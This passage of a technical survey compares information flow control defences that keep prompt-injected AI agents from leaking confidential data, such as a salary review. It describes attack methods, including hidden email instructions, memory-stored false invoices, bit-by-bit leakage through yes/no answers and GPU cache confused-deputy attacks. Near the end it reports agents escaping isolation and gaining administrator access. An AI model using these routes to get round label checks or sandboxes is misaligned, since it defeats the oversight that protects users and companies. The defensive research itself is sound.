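| The planner searches for the plan | Stores the plan in variable 1 (trusted; Ben, Chloe) and the email in variable 2 (untrusted; Chloe, outsider) | Trusted; everyone |
| The planner requests a summary of variable 1 | Sends variable 1 to the isolated model and stores the summary in variable 3 (trusted; Ben, Chloe) | Trusted; everyone |
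| The planner asks to email variable 3 to Ben | Finds that the call satisfies both rules and sends the email | Trusted; everyone |

The planner never reads the hidden instruction. An agent without variables would have put both documents in its context during the search. The context would then have been untrusted and open only to Chloe, since

{Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Chloe, outsider} = {Chloe}.

Her perfectly reasonable email to Ben would have failed both rules.

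The planner might also make a mistake and ask for a summary of both variables. The isolated model could then follow the hidden instruction, but it could do no more than write a bad summary. That summary would be labeled untrusted and readable only by Chloe, so the recipient rule would block sending it to Ben. The either-rule policy might still allow the email, because the planner decided to send it before reading anything untrusted. In their tests, Costa and colleagues applied the trusted-action rule only to that decision, but a stricter version also checks the contents of the message.

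If the planner inspects the outsider's email, it may itself follow the instruction. It could fetch the salary review and try to send it to the outsider. The outsider is not allowed to read the review, and the context is now untrusted, so the call violates both rules.

The check must also cover what a tool will read while it runs. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a tool that fetches a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. Before the call, the context contains nothing from the ledger, so checking the context alone would allow the call. Their system therefore includes the ledger's expected label in the check.

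Another gap is that FIDES by default checks only tool calls, not the agent's final reply, on the assumption that showing the user a reply is harmless. The Copilot leaks through images show that this isn't always true. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can move the check earlier to cover replies too.

### Answers of a fixed type

Sometimes the planner needs to know what a document contains before it can choose its next step. Suppose Chloe asks the agent to read her last three emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, add the meeting to her calendar. If the planner inspects the emails, the trusted-action rule then prevents it from changing the calendar.

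FIDES solves this by having the isolated model answer a narrower question, which is whether any of these emails requests a meeting. The software restricts the model's output to "yes" or "no", and the planner inspects the answer. If it is "yes", the planner has the isolated model extract the date and the names into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool.

Costa and colleagues add the type of an answer to its label. They order types by how much information each can carry, with yes/no answers at the bottom, choices from a fixed list above them, and free text at the top. A policy can then allow an action based on an untrusted "yes" but not on an untrusted paragraph, since a yes/no answer can't contain a hidden instruction.

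A yes/no answer reveals at most one bit, but *n* of them can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities, and

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Twenty yes/no answers are therefore enough to find any whole-number salary up to about a million. The first question could be whether the salary is above 524,288, and each later question could halve the remaining range. If a policy let such answers from the salary review reach Ben, he could learn a colleague's exact pay.

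The types in the labels don't prevent this, because the join of two yes/no labels is another yes/no label. The software would also have to count the bits released from each document. For example, it could require Ana's approval after three bits, which can distinguish only eight salary bands.

An answer of the right type can still be false. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a fixed format restricts the model to permitted values, but an attacker can still make it choose the wrong one. A false "yes" about a meeting puts a bogus entry in Chloe's calendar, while a false "yes" about whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine could cost the company a large payment. Their system therefore keeps such answers untrusted unless the company has explicitly decided otherwise.

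### What explicit secrecy leaves open

Explicit secrecy is the formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues establish for this kind of label tracking. Suppose *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two versions of the company's data that look identical to Ben, although the salary review differs between them. Let *g* be the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that, after the same sequence runs on both versions, the results still look identical to Ben:

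if *d*₁ =_Ben *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =_Ben *g*(*d*₂).

The definition rules out copying a salary into an email to Ben, because the two results would differ. But it compares the two versions only under the same sequence of calls, so it doesn't cover cases where a different salary review would have led the agent to make different calls.

Suppose Chloe tells the agent to check the salary review for a hiring freeze. If there is one, the agent should send Ben the handbook's page on overtime, and if not, the page on recruitment. Ben is allowed to read both pages, and neither contains anything from the review, but he can still infer whether there is a freeze from which page he receives.

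FIDES allows this even under the recipient rule, because a handbook page stored in a variable keeps its own label after the planner has read the review. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a related system for agents that use web browsers, instead combines the context's label with the label of every variable in a call, so neither page could go to Ben under the recipient rule. However, Ben might learn something from receiving nothing, as with the unsent hiring note in the previous section.

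Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover the time an action takes or the length of a network message. Costa and colleagues argue that it is still strong enough to stop most practical prompt injections. Their argument is reasonable for attacks that try to copy text out of a mailbox, but less reassuring if Ben can ask an assistant many questions and watch what it does.

### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

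Google DeepMind published a similar defence, CaMeL, in 2025. Both systems build on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into a model that plans and an isolated model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL does this. The planning model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program. When a step needs information from a document, the interpreter calls the isolated model, which returns a structured value such as a date or a name.

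The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

For Chloe's request, the program would fetch the project plan, summarise it and email the result to Ben. The outsider's email could not add a fourth step, because the program was complete before any software opened the email. FIDES plans one step at a time and can inspect a document before choosing the next step, but the context label then becomes stricter. FIDES is therefore more suitable if Chloe asks the agent to do whatever tasks her manager's latest email contains, since nobody can write that program in advance.

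A fixed program can still branch. If it creates a calendar entry when an email requests a meeting, the sender can trigger that entry by requesting a meeting. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. The sender can choose between the program's existing branches but can't add a new one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that the separation guarantees this limit only if the isolated model has no control over the plan's structure.

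Fixing the steps also doesn't protect the values they use. Suppose the program looks up Ben's address in a recent message. An attacker who wrote that message could supply a different address, and the program would send the summary there without departing from the plan. CaMeL's tags are meant to catch this, but they can do so only if the policy checks the address.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for CaMeL-style programs, under which changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. In its example program, the policy tests an email's subject and body but not the recipient's address, which the isolated model took from an untrusted message. The theorem still holds, but whoever wrote that message can decide where the email goes. This may be fine for a reply to the sender, but it would be a serious mistake for an email about salaries.

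Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the complete program before the agent calls any tools. They translate the program into a diagram of its possible steps, then use software called a model checker to search every path through the diagram for rule violations. A rule might forbid direct messages to recipients from untrusted sources, or require an approval before a particular action. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program. The method catches some bad plans, but it can also reject safe ones because it simplifies loops.

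### The 2025 test results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It also has 36 attack tasks, in which text planted in the agent's data is meant to make the agent do something else. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any of the attacks used it.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These figures exclude attacks that the benchmark had misjudged and some that only changed the wording of a reply, such as by making the agent praise a particular hotel. The labels don't prevent such changes in wording, although the interface could mark the text as untrusted.

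The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 84% | 84% |
| Basic, with checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50% | 61% |

Under the same policies, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. o1 made fewer mistakes with variables, such as confusing their names. The exception was travel, where the basic planner did better with both models. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context, so hiding text made those tasks harder without much benefit.

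FIDES also failed some tasks by design. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The file is untrusted, so the policy blocks the resulting payments. The test left out the restriction to yes/no or fixed-list answers. Including it might have made a few more tasks possible.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation partly because recent models resist its standard attacks even without a defence.

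### Counting requests for approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the fall from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o is an unfair measure of how much performance is lost to security. In practice, agents without information flow control often ask a person to approve every consequential action. The 84% figure applies only if the agent can take any number of these actions without approval, and the 50% figure only if nobody ever approves an exception.

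They propose two other measures. One is the total number of approvals across all the tasks an agent completes. The other is the share of tasks it completes with no more than *k* approvals each:

TCR@*k* = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals ÷ all tasks.

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 measures what the agent can do without asking anyone.

Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and policies. FIDES's planner doesn't receive them, so it may read an untrusted document even when this will block its next action. Prudentia requires the planner to state why it needs to inspect a variable and which tools it will call afterwards.

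Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which means marking untrusted text as trusted. Suppose Chloe's manager sends her ten tasks in an email that the system labels untrusted. She may have to approve all ten actions unless she endorses the email, which takes one approval and lets the agent carry out the tasks.

The table shows the AgentDojo results for GPT-5. Every agent needed approval for any action that its checks couldn't clear, and the basic agent without labels needed it for all consequential actions.

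| Agent | Tasks completed, unlimited approvals | Total approvals | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no labels | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic, with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Prudentia needed about one approval for every ten tasks it completed, and it completed twice as many tasks without approval as the basic agent did. Its advantage over FIDES was smaller with o3-mini, where it needed 16.4 total approvals and FIDES needed 18.8. With GPT-4o, it completed only 42.5% of tasks without approval, while FIDES completed 50.3%. Planning around labels seems to require a fairly capable model.

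On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But this was close to the easiest possible case for the method, because the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to read untrusted text.

The additional planning makes Prudentia more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, it cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, about 4 to 10 times as much as the basic agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost.

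Fewer approvals are also not necessarily safer, because endorsing a document is a bigger decision than approving one action. If Chloe endorses a long email and misses an instruction near the end, the agent can act on that instruction without asking her again. The tests assumed a user who never makes this mistake. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar blanket approval for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

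### Do strict rules block too much useful work?

Even with better planning, some requests need an exception. Kravchenko and colleagues argue that ordinary information flow control often leaves an agent stuck after it reads untrusted text. They prove that, in their model, reading more documents cannot fix a failed recipient or trust check, because each new document can only tighten the label.

The APPA system responds to a blocked call with a list of permitted remedies. These can include asking an authorised person to approve that exact call, using a trusted program to remove the restricted parts of a document, or reading a document in a separate branch so that the main context keeps its label. An approval applies to one call and doesn't loosen the label for later ones.

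In tests on 20 simulated corporate workflows with three recent models, APPA completed 87% to 91% of the tasks, and no attacks succeeded in 600 runs. Two versions of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks against them succeeded.

This comparison is less informative than it looks. Kravchenko works at Archestra, a software vendor, and the researchers configured both versions of FIDES themselves. They acknowledge that the FIDES policies lacked rules needed for the tests, such as limits on exact recipients and the order of steps.

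A comparison within APPA is better evidence. With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the suggested remedies reduced task completion from 88% to 35%, and removing the separate branches reduced it to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case. Much of the lost usefulness therefore came from the agent having no way to recover from a refusal, which the company could fix without weakening the rules.

Zverev and colleagues provide evidence from current models in a harder environment, the web browser. A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and the same click tool might open a page or delete an account. Their system, SPIDES, lets the agent type into a form if the action satisfies either rule. Clicking or submitting a form on a site where the user may have an account must satisfy the trusted-action rule. SPIDES always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

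Researchers built 28 linked websites to test SPIDES, with 56 user tasks and 56 attacks, and ran the tests with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They assumed that an attacker could dictate the output of any model that had read untrusted text, so that the results would not depend on a model's own resistance. SPIDES blocked every attack and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the user tasks, averaging 1.84 approvals per completed task. A competing system averaged 0.22 approvals, but 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks against it succeeded.

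With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed more tasks than an unprotected agent, partly because it hid login details from the main model. When the model could see those details, the provider's safety filters refused some requests.

Almost two approvals per task is still a lot for someone who uses an agent all day. SPIDES also depends on website operators to label each part of a page correctly, which few have any reason to do yet. Labels are easier to supply inside a company that controls both the documents and the assistant. The number of approval requests varies with the type of work. In tests of *Flowsh* on command-line tasks, only 29 of 181 completed runs included a request for approval.

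Better design can reduce how much usefulness a system loses under strict label rules, but probably can't eliminate the loss. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated many arrangements of agents and tools under such rules. The arrangement strongly affected how much usefulness was lost, with correlations of up to 0.96, but no design prevented the loss entirely. Companies will still need declassification and someone to decide when to allow it.

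Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. In that version, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. If nobody labels the tool that reads outside email, a hidden instruction in a message can pass the trusted-action rule. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private would be safer, but it would lead to more approval requests until developers labelled their tools.

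The wording of those requests also matters. In the same announcement, Microsoft acknowledges that the current prompts give users limited information about why the software blocked an action. It suggests showing where untrusted data came from, or who would gain access to which information. To make a sensible decision, Chloe needs to see that Ben is about to receive text from the salary review, not just that the agent is about to send an email.

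## Carrying labels across memory, subagents and shell commands

An agent that checks labels before every tool call can still leak a salary review a week later. FIDES erases its labels when a run ends, according to *MemLineage* (2026), a paper on agent memory. But the information often remains in a saved note, a summary sent to another agent or a file.

Suppose Chloe asks the assistant on Monday whether the project can afford another engineer. It reads the project plan and the salary review, answers her, and saves a note that a new engineer would cost 82,000, the current engineers' average salary. The note should have the label {Chloe}, but the memory store keeps only the text. On Thursday, Chloe and Ben ask about hiring in a shared chat, and the assistant finds the note. It has read no restricted document that day, so its context still counts as open to everyone, and Ben sees the figure.

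| Boundary | What crosses it | How the label gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note about engineers' pay | The store saves the text without its label |
| Another agent | A summary of the salary review | The receiving agent treats the summary as an ordinary request |
| Shell command | A spreadsheet that combines the plan and the review | The text never enters the model's context, so the context's label doesn't change |

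Software can't restore a lost label by searching for the original wording, because models paraphrase and combine what they read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that data will leak between sessions by default unless labels on memory are mandatory.

### Labelling a memory by its audience

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) gives each memory a label listing the people present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use the memory only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. If the software can't determine who is present, it uses only public memories.

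A note drawn from several memories gets the intersection of their lists. Where possible, the software writes separate notes instead. In Chloe's case, it could save the project budget for {Ben, Chloe} and the average pay for {Ana, Chloe}, so the budget would still be available in Thursday's chat. If the software can't identify all of a note's sources, it saves nothing. The owner can share a note with one more group, but that permission doesn't extend to summaries of the note.

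In tests on 10,000 invented conversation histories, ordinary memory search put forbidden items into 82% of the model's contexts. Liu's check let none into 200,000 contexts, as its design requires. It also raised the share of relevant, permitted memories among the top five results by 30 percentage points, because forbidden memories no longer took up places.

A note based on company documents should inherit the documents' labels as well as record who was present in the conversation. With only the list of people present, if the assistant once showed Ben a salary by mistake, he would be in that memory's audience, and the assistant could repeat the figure to him indefinitely. The labels also need protection, since an attacker who can write to the memory store could change them. *MemLineage* identifies this weakness in NeuroTaint, which doesn't protect its labels cryptographically.

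### SPA and the stored invoice

*SPA* describes an attack that takes two days. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch a supplier's invoice and remember the details, but an attacker has put a false account number on the invoice. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay it, and the false number goes into the payment. The agent takes the steps the user wanted, so checking only those steps would not reveal the attack.

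SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a description. The label combines a confidentiality level with a trust level, on scales the company defines. The description gives the value's format, its purpose and the request that produced it. When a new request arrives, the planner sees the descriptions but not the values, and writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Software then works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the plan if a tool would receive data that is too confidential or not trusted enough. A stored value keeps its original label, so on Tuesday the account number would still be untrusted and the payment would fail the check.

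Checking the whole plan in advance also helps with the hiring-freeze example from the previous section, in which Ben could infer a freeze from which handbook page he received. In SPA, a step inside a branch inherits the condition's label, so SPA would reject a plan that chose Ben's page by reading the salary review. It would reject the plan before reading the review, so Ben couldn't learn anything from the lack of a message either. A plan that passes the check can still stop halfway, for example because a document has an unexpected format, which could reveal something to someone waiting for a later message.

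In the threat model, an attacker may control outside documents, tool results and the tools themselves, but not the user's requests or the company's policies. The planner also sees earlier requests, which can be sensitive, so Ana, Ben and Chloe would each need a separate store.

To test memory, the researchers split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and ran 949 attacks in each setting.

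| Setting | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single request, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, no label checks, planner sees stored values | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Several requests, no label checks, planner sees descriptions | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, label checks, planner sees descriptions | 35.3% | 0.2% |

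Hiding the stored values reduced performance only slightly. When an earlier request had saved the needed result, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. The label checks reduced performance much more, mainly because many ordinary tasks use outside data in actions that require trusted data. SPA does not let users approve exceptions.

The attack results are weak evidence of whether the labels help, since almost every attack failed even without them. Two attacks were counted as successes with label checks on, but these appear to be scoring errors, because SPA had already rejected the plans. The paper acknowledges that the attacks were designed for single requests and barely test delayed attacks through memory.

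### Subagents inside a typed program

An agent may need to start other agents, called subagents, and use their results to complete a large task. The isolated models in FIDES and CaMeL have no tools, so they can't follow a link or look up a name. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) let subagents keep their tools and limit them with labels.

Their system, ELBA, has the agent write its actions as a program in Haskell, where a function's type specifies the kind of result it produces and the effects it can have, such as writing a file. ELBA checks the program's types before running it. If the developer asked for a number, a program that also deletes files has the wrong type, so ELBA doesn't run it.

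The program must control information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO gives each computation a current label that covers both confidentiality and trust, and the label becomes stricter as the computation reads restricted or untrusted data. Before any write, LIO compares this label with the destination. The types prevent the agent from bypassing LIO, which checks the labels while the program runs.

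Suppose Chloe asks for a message to Ben about the project. The main agent gives the job to a subagent, which reads the plan, looks up the salary review and writes a draft. The subagent returns the draft sealed, with the label {Chloe}. The main agent can pass it to the messaging tool without reading it, so its own label stays the same, but the tool will not send it to Ben. If the subagent had used only the plan, the tool would have sent the message. The main agent can give a subagent stricter limits than its own, but not looser ones.

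Zhou and colleagues prove that adding agents doesn't weaken any guarantee that Haskell's type system gives for ordinary programs. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that asks a model for code, checks the code's type and runs it. The code may call further agents, so the proof repeats the replacement at every level, up to a fixed depth. The result is an ordinary program that makes the same tool calls, so the guarantee applies to it. The proof works for any model, however badly it behaves, but it assumes that the developer labelled every tool correctly.

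The tests used AgentDojo's Slack tasks and four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The models resisted all the standard attacks even without labels, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a worse case in which a subagent that read an attack received the attacker's instructions as its task. Without labels, 16% to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With labels, the number of successful attacks was zero out of 735 for each model, after the researchers corrected a scoring error by hand. The labels also reduced task completion under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%.

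Without an attack, ELBA with labels completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, and CaMeL with its own policies completed 4 to 6. Some of this gap may come from differences between the policies rather than the designs. ELBA also took about three times as long, because it calls the model again as new data comes in. Only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model couldn't write a program with the right type.

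ELBA can keep labels attached because the agents belong to one program. Agents run by different companies would have to send labels with their messages, and the sender would have to trust the receiver to enforce them. *AgentKernel* (2026) never automatically shares highly sensitive memories between agents. This also limits the clean-up after a mistake, because harmful information is harder to remove once other agents have received it (*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, 2026).

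### Following files through shell commands

Many agents can also type commands into a shell, the text interface programmers use to run software. One command can start several programs, read thousands of files and contact a website, and its text may reveal none of this. *Flowsh* therefore tracks what a command does while it runs.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file the command opens, and a proxy handles all its network traffic. The command's label is the join

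context ⊕ files opened ⊕ sites contacted,

where each label contains a set of readers and a trust level. If the monitor misses a file, Flowsh uses the most restrictive label.

Flowsh first puts file changes into a temporary layer. When the command finishes, it checks the changes against its policy and either applies them or asks the user. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. It stores each new file's label in metadata that remains when the agent or the computer restarts. It also labels file names, since a file called "redundancies" reveals something even to people who can't open it.

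If the agent runs a command that combines the plan and the review into a spreadsheet, the new file gets the label {Chloe}. An agent that opens the file in a new session a week later inherits that restriction. But the label is not an ordinary file permission, so if Flowsh's policy let the agent save the spreadsheet in a shared folder, Ben could open it with his own software. To prevent this, the company would have to label the folder too, so that Flowsh blocked the save.

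The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks and 19 attacks, running each three times. As in the SPIDES tests, the attacker could dictate the output of any model that had read the attacker's text. They compared Flowsh with an unrestricted sandbox and a standard sandbox with fixed lists of permitted websites and files.

| System | Tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approvals | Successful attacks, no approvals |
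|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh is clearly better when someone can answer its approval requests. Without approvals, it stopped the last few attacks that the standard sandbox missed, but completed fewer tasks. On the difficult tasks, which combined untrusted and confidential data, Flowsh completed 78% of runs with approvals but only 22% without.

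The tests assumed a person who always approves the right requests. They also used the either-rule policy from the previous section for network requests, so Flowsh would not have stopped an agent from sending out the salary review by mistake. A company can require the recipient rule instead, but a person would then have to approve more requests.

In a speed test, each command took 0.4 to 1.0 seconds in Flowsh, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the unrestricted sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. Flowsh also stops every program when its command ends, so the agent can't leave a server running in the background.

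### A model that approves releases

The three systems above compare labels in ordinary code. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) adds a language model as a declassifier, which can approve a release that the labels alone would block.

Their attacker is a person who writes to someone's assistant and hides no instructions in documents. The attacker gets private data by making the disclosure look like ordinary work:

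- The assistant fills in its part of a shared page, and private records go from its files to everyone who can read the page.
- The assistant tidies a list that mixes true and false entries. It writes nothing private, but the entries it leaves in place reveal which ones are true.
- The request arrives through one channel and the disclosure goes out through another, so a check that follows a single conversation misses the connection.

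FlowSeal keeps a register of sensitive records with their owners and permitted recipients. Code intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something, allowing messages to trusted recipients and blocking those to banned ones. If the recipient is unknown, the code sends the protected records and the proposed message to a separate judge model, which outputs only "safe" or "blocked". The assistant can also request an owner's consent to share a record.

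Shim and colleagues make a reasonable case for the judge. Ordinary code calls the judge, so an attacker can't persuade the assistant to skip it. The judge never receives the conversation, so a misleading explanation there can't influence it directly. Its task is narrow, and it can recognise a paraphrase or a revealing deletion that a search for matching words would miss.

The table gives the average share of sensitive items leaked in 105 scenarios, each run three times. The comparison system had strict instructions in its prompt to check identities and obtain consent.

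| Disguise | Instructions in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Mixed list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the mixed-list attack obtained 34.7% of the items from an assistant using another model-based defence and none from one using FlowSeal. The other defence was only advisory, so the assistant could ignore it.

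To measure the judge's contribution, Shim and colleagues replaced it with a fixed answer and repeated the shared-page attack.

| Answer for unknown recipients | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The judge decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

FlowSeal needs its judge to be usable, partly because its tracking is so coarse. It treats every registered record as if the assistant had already read it, so every message to an unknown recipient needs a decision. A system like FIDES could let the assistant send general advice without a judge, as long as the records had stayed out of the assistant's context. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, and they wrongly say that a language model performs its policy checks. The 1.3% leakage with everything "blocked" suggests that a few leaks bypassed the judge or that the scoring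 was slightly inaccurate.

### When the judge is wrong

Shim and colleagues prove that, in their model of the system, content derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the judge wrongly answers "safe". The proof does not establish how often the judge makes this mistake, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy.

One of the paper's examples shows that a verdict can be unreliable. The owner had refused consent, so the assistant rewrote the private information in vaguer terms and asked for a check. The judge's verdict was "safe", but the same kind of check blocked the text when the assistant tried to post it. FlowSeal prevented the leak only because it checked twice and got different results.

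Assistants often rewrite a blocked message and try again, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly passed 2% of disclosures at random, the first leak would take 50 attempts on average. Shim and colleagues also warn that someone could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless.

The judge is also not fully isolated, because it has to read the proposed message. If a prompt injection controlled the assistant, it could put instructions for the judge into that message. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model and rely on other defences against it. The verdict can also leak information. If Ben gets the assistant to post guesses at a colleague's salary, and the judge blocks only correct guesses, he can learn the salary by seeing which guess is blocked. The judge's instructions require it to block denials as well as confirmations,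 but this prevents the leak only if the judge does so every time.

A perfect judge would still miss records that nobody had registered. In one test, FlowSeal released a health detail for this reason.

FlowSeal also often withheld records it should have shared. When the owner was willing to consent, it delivered only 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the systems that relied on prompts. It asked for consent less often than those systems did.

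For the salary review, a judge would be safer as an extra check on messages that the labels already allow. It might catch an email that the either-rule policy lets through by mistake, and if it didn't, the company would be no worse off. If Ana wants to release something that the labels block, she should approve it herself.

### Trust, manual work and new tools

The four systems differ most in what happens when a developer adds a tool and forgets to label it.

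| System | What the company must trust | What the developer writes | A new tool without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | The plan checker, the software that runs plans and the tool policies | Two label scales, and rules for every tool's inputs and outputs | The paper gives no default |
| ELBA | Haskell, LIO and the code that connects each tool | A typed, label-checking version of each tool | The agent can't call it |
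| Flowsh | The operating system, the monitors, the settings and the user's other programs | Labels for files and websites, and rules for writing and sending | Flowsh tracks it if it runs in the shell |
| FlowSeal | The intercepting code, the tools, the register of records and the judge | Record owners, lists of recipients and a category for each tool | It runs without a check |

ELBA has the safest default because a forgotten label causes a type error, which the developer will notice the first time the agent tries to use the tool. In FlowSeal's published algorithm, a tool outside the known categories runs, so a new messaging tool could send the salary review without the judge checking it. Microsoft's experimental version of FIDES has a similar weakness.

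Flowsh needs the least work for new command-line programs, because it tracks the files and websites they use. Its protection still depends on the default labels for those files and websites. In the tests, Flowsh cautiously treated unlabelled files as untrusted and private to the user, but it treated most websites as public. If the company kept the salary review on an unlabelled internal website, a command could download the review and save it as public. Tools that run outside the shell also need their own connection to Flowsh's labels.

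Consent in FlowSeal is supposed to cover only particular records, but the published algorithm checks whether a recipient is trusted before it looks at which records are in the message. If a developer followed the algorithm literally, Ana's approval to share one salary figure with a recipient could also let that person see the rest of the review.

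## Attacks beneath the label checks, and cross-layer protection

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, stores its running label in an ordinary variable inside the planner's program. Anyone who could write to the program's memory could set the variable back to "everyone", and later checks would let the salary review through.

In their 2024 survey, Banerjee and colleagues claimed that current IFC methods in general focus on algorithms and overlook system-level attacks. They call an attack algorithmic if it relies only on a model's inputs and outputs or its training data, as prompt injection does. A system-level attack targets the software or hardware beneath the application, such as a library or a memory chip. Cross-layer IFC would extend label enforcement to those layers.

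Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, use "system-level" quite differently from Banerjee, for any defence that treats the model as untrusted and restricts it from outside. FIDES is a system-level defence in their sense, but it could still be vulnerable to a system-level attack in Banerjee's sense. The disagreement is mostly about words, since Christodorescu and colleagues also want enforcement at several layers, including hardware.

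### What a label check trusts

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists what a defence outside the model has to rely on: the operating system, the software that isolates programs, the policy, and the code that enforces it. With IFC, the defence also relies on the labels and the code that passes them on. An assistant that retrieves documents depends on a few more components.

| Component | What the label check relies on it to do | A failure that exposes the salary review |
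|---|---|---|
| Vector database | Apply the permission filter as written | It returns the review's chunks to Ben |
| Label store | Keep reader lists unchanged | Someone adds Ben to the review's list |
| Tools | Label their results correctly and send data only to the stated recipient | The email tool saves a copy of Chloe's message in a log that Ben can read |
| Runtime and libraries | Run every check and keep requests apart | Text from Chloe's session turns up in Ben's |
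| Operating system | Keep programs out of each other's memory | Another program reads the model's prompt |
| Hardware | Store data reliably and keep it isolated | A memory fault changes a label |

These components are large. In *Here is a GIFT* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues counted 146,000 lines of code in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and 2.4 million in PyTorch, a library that many AI systems use. They also found 31 publicly catalogued security flaws in vLLM, 18 in PyTorch and 439 in TensorFlow, another AI library. These counts partly reflect how hard people have looked for flaws, so TensorFlow isn't necessarily the least safe of the three. vLLM alone had 7,500 code changes in a year, and nobody can review that much code thoroughly.

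### Reaching data without passing the check

In 2023, a bug in a caching system let some ChatGPT users see the titles and histories of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. No attacker was involved. The software gave one user's data to another, with no label check in between.

Shi and colleagues showed that an attacker could cause a similar leak on purpose. They used a known flaw, since fixed, to take control of an old version of vLLM, then made the graphics processor (GPU) use one user's cached data while answering another user. Two test users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their own name, and the model greeted both as Alice. They call this a confused-deputy attack because the GPU ran only legitimate programs, but the compromised software pointed them at the wrong data. In the company's case, the source would be Chloe's prompt, the path shared GPU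 memory, and the destination Ben's reply.

An agent can also do this without an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, when the company had disabled some of the models' safeguards. Agents that were supposed to run in isolation communicated with each other and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

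The package service was allowed to make outside requests, and the agents got it to make requests for them, much as the EchoLeak attacker used Teams. The paper attributes the incident to poor implementation and rejects the conclusion that containment is hopeless. But the incident does show that the software enforcing the labels has to withstand the agent itself, since an agent with administrator access to the machine that holds its label checks could switch them off.

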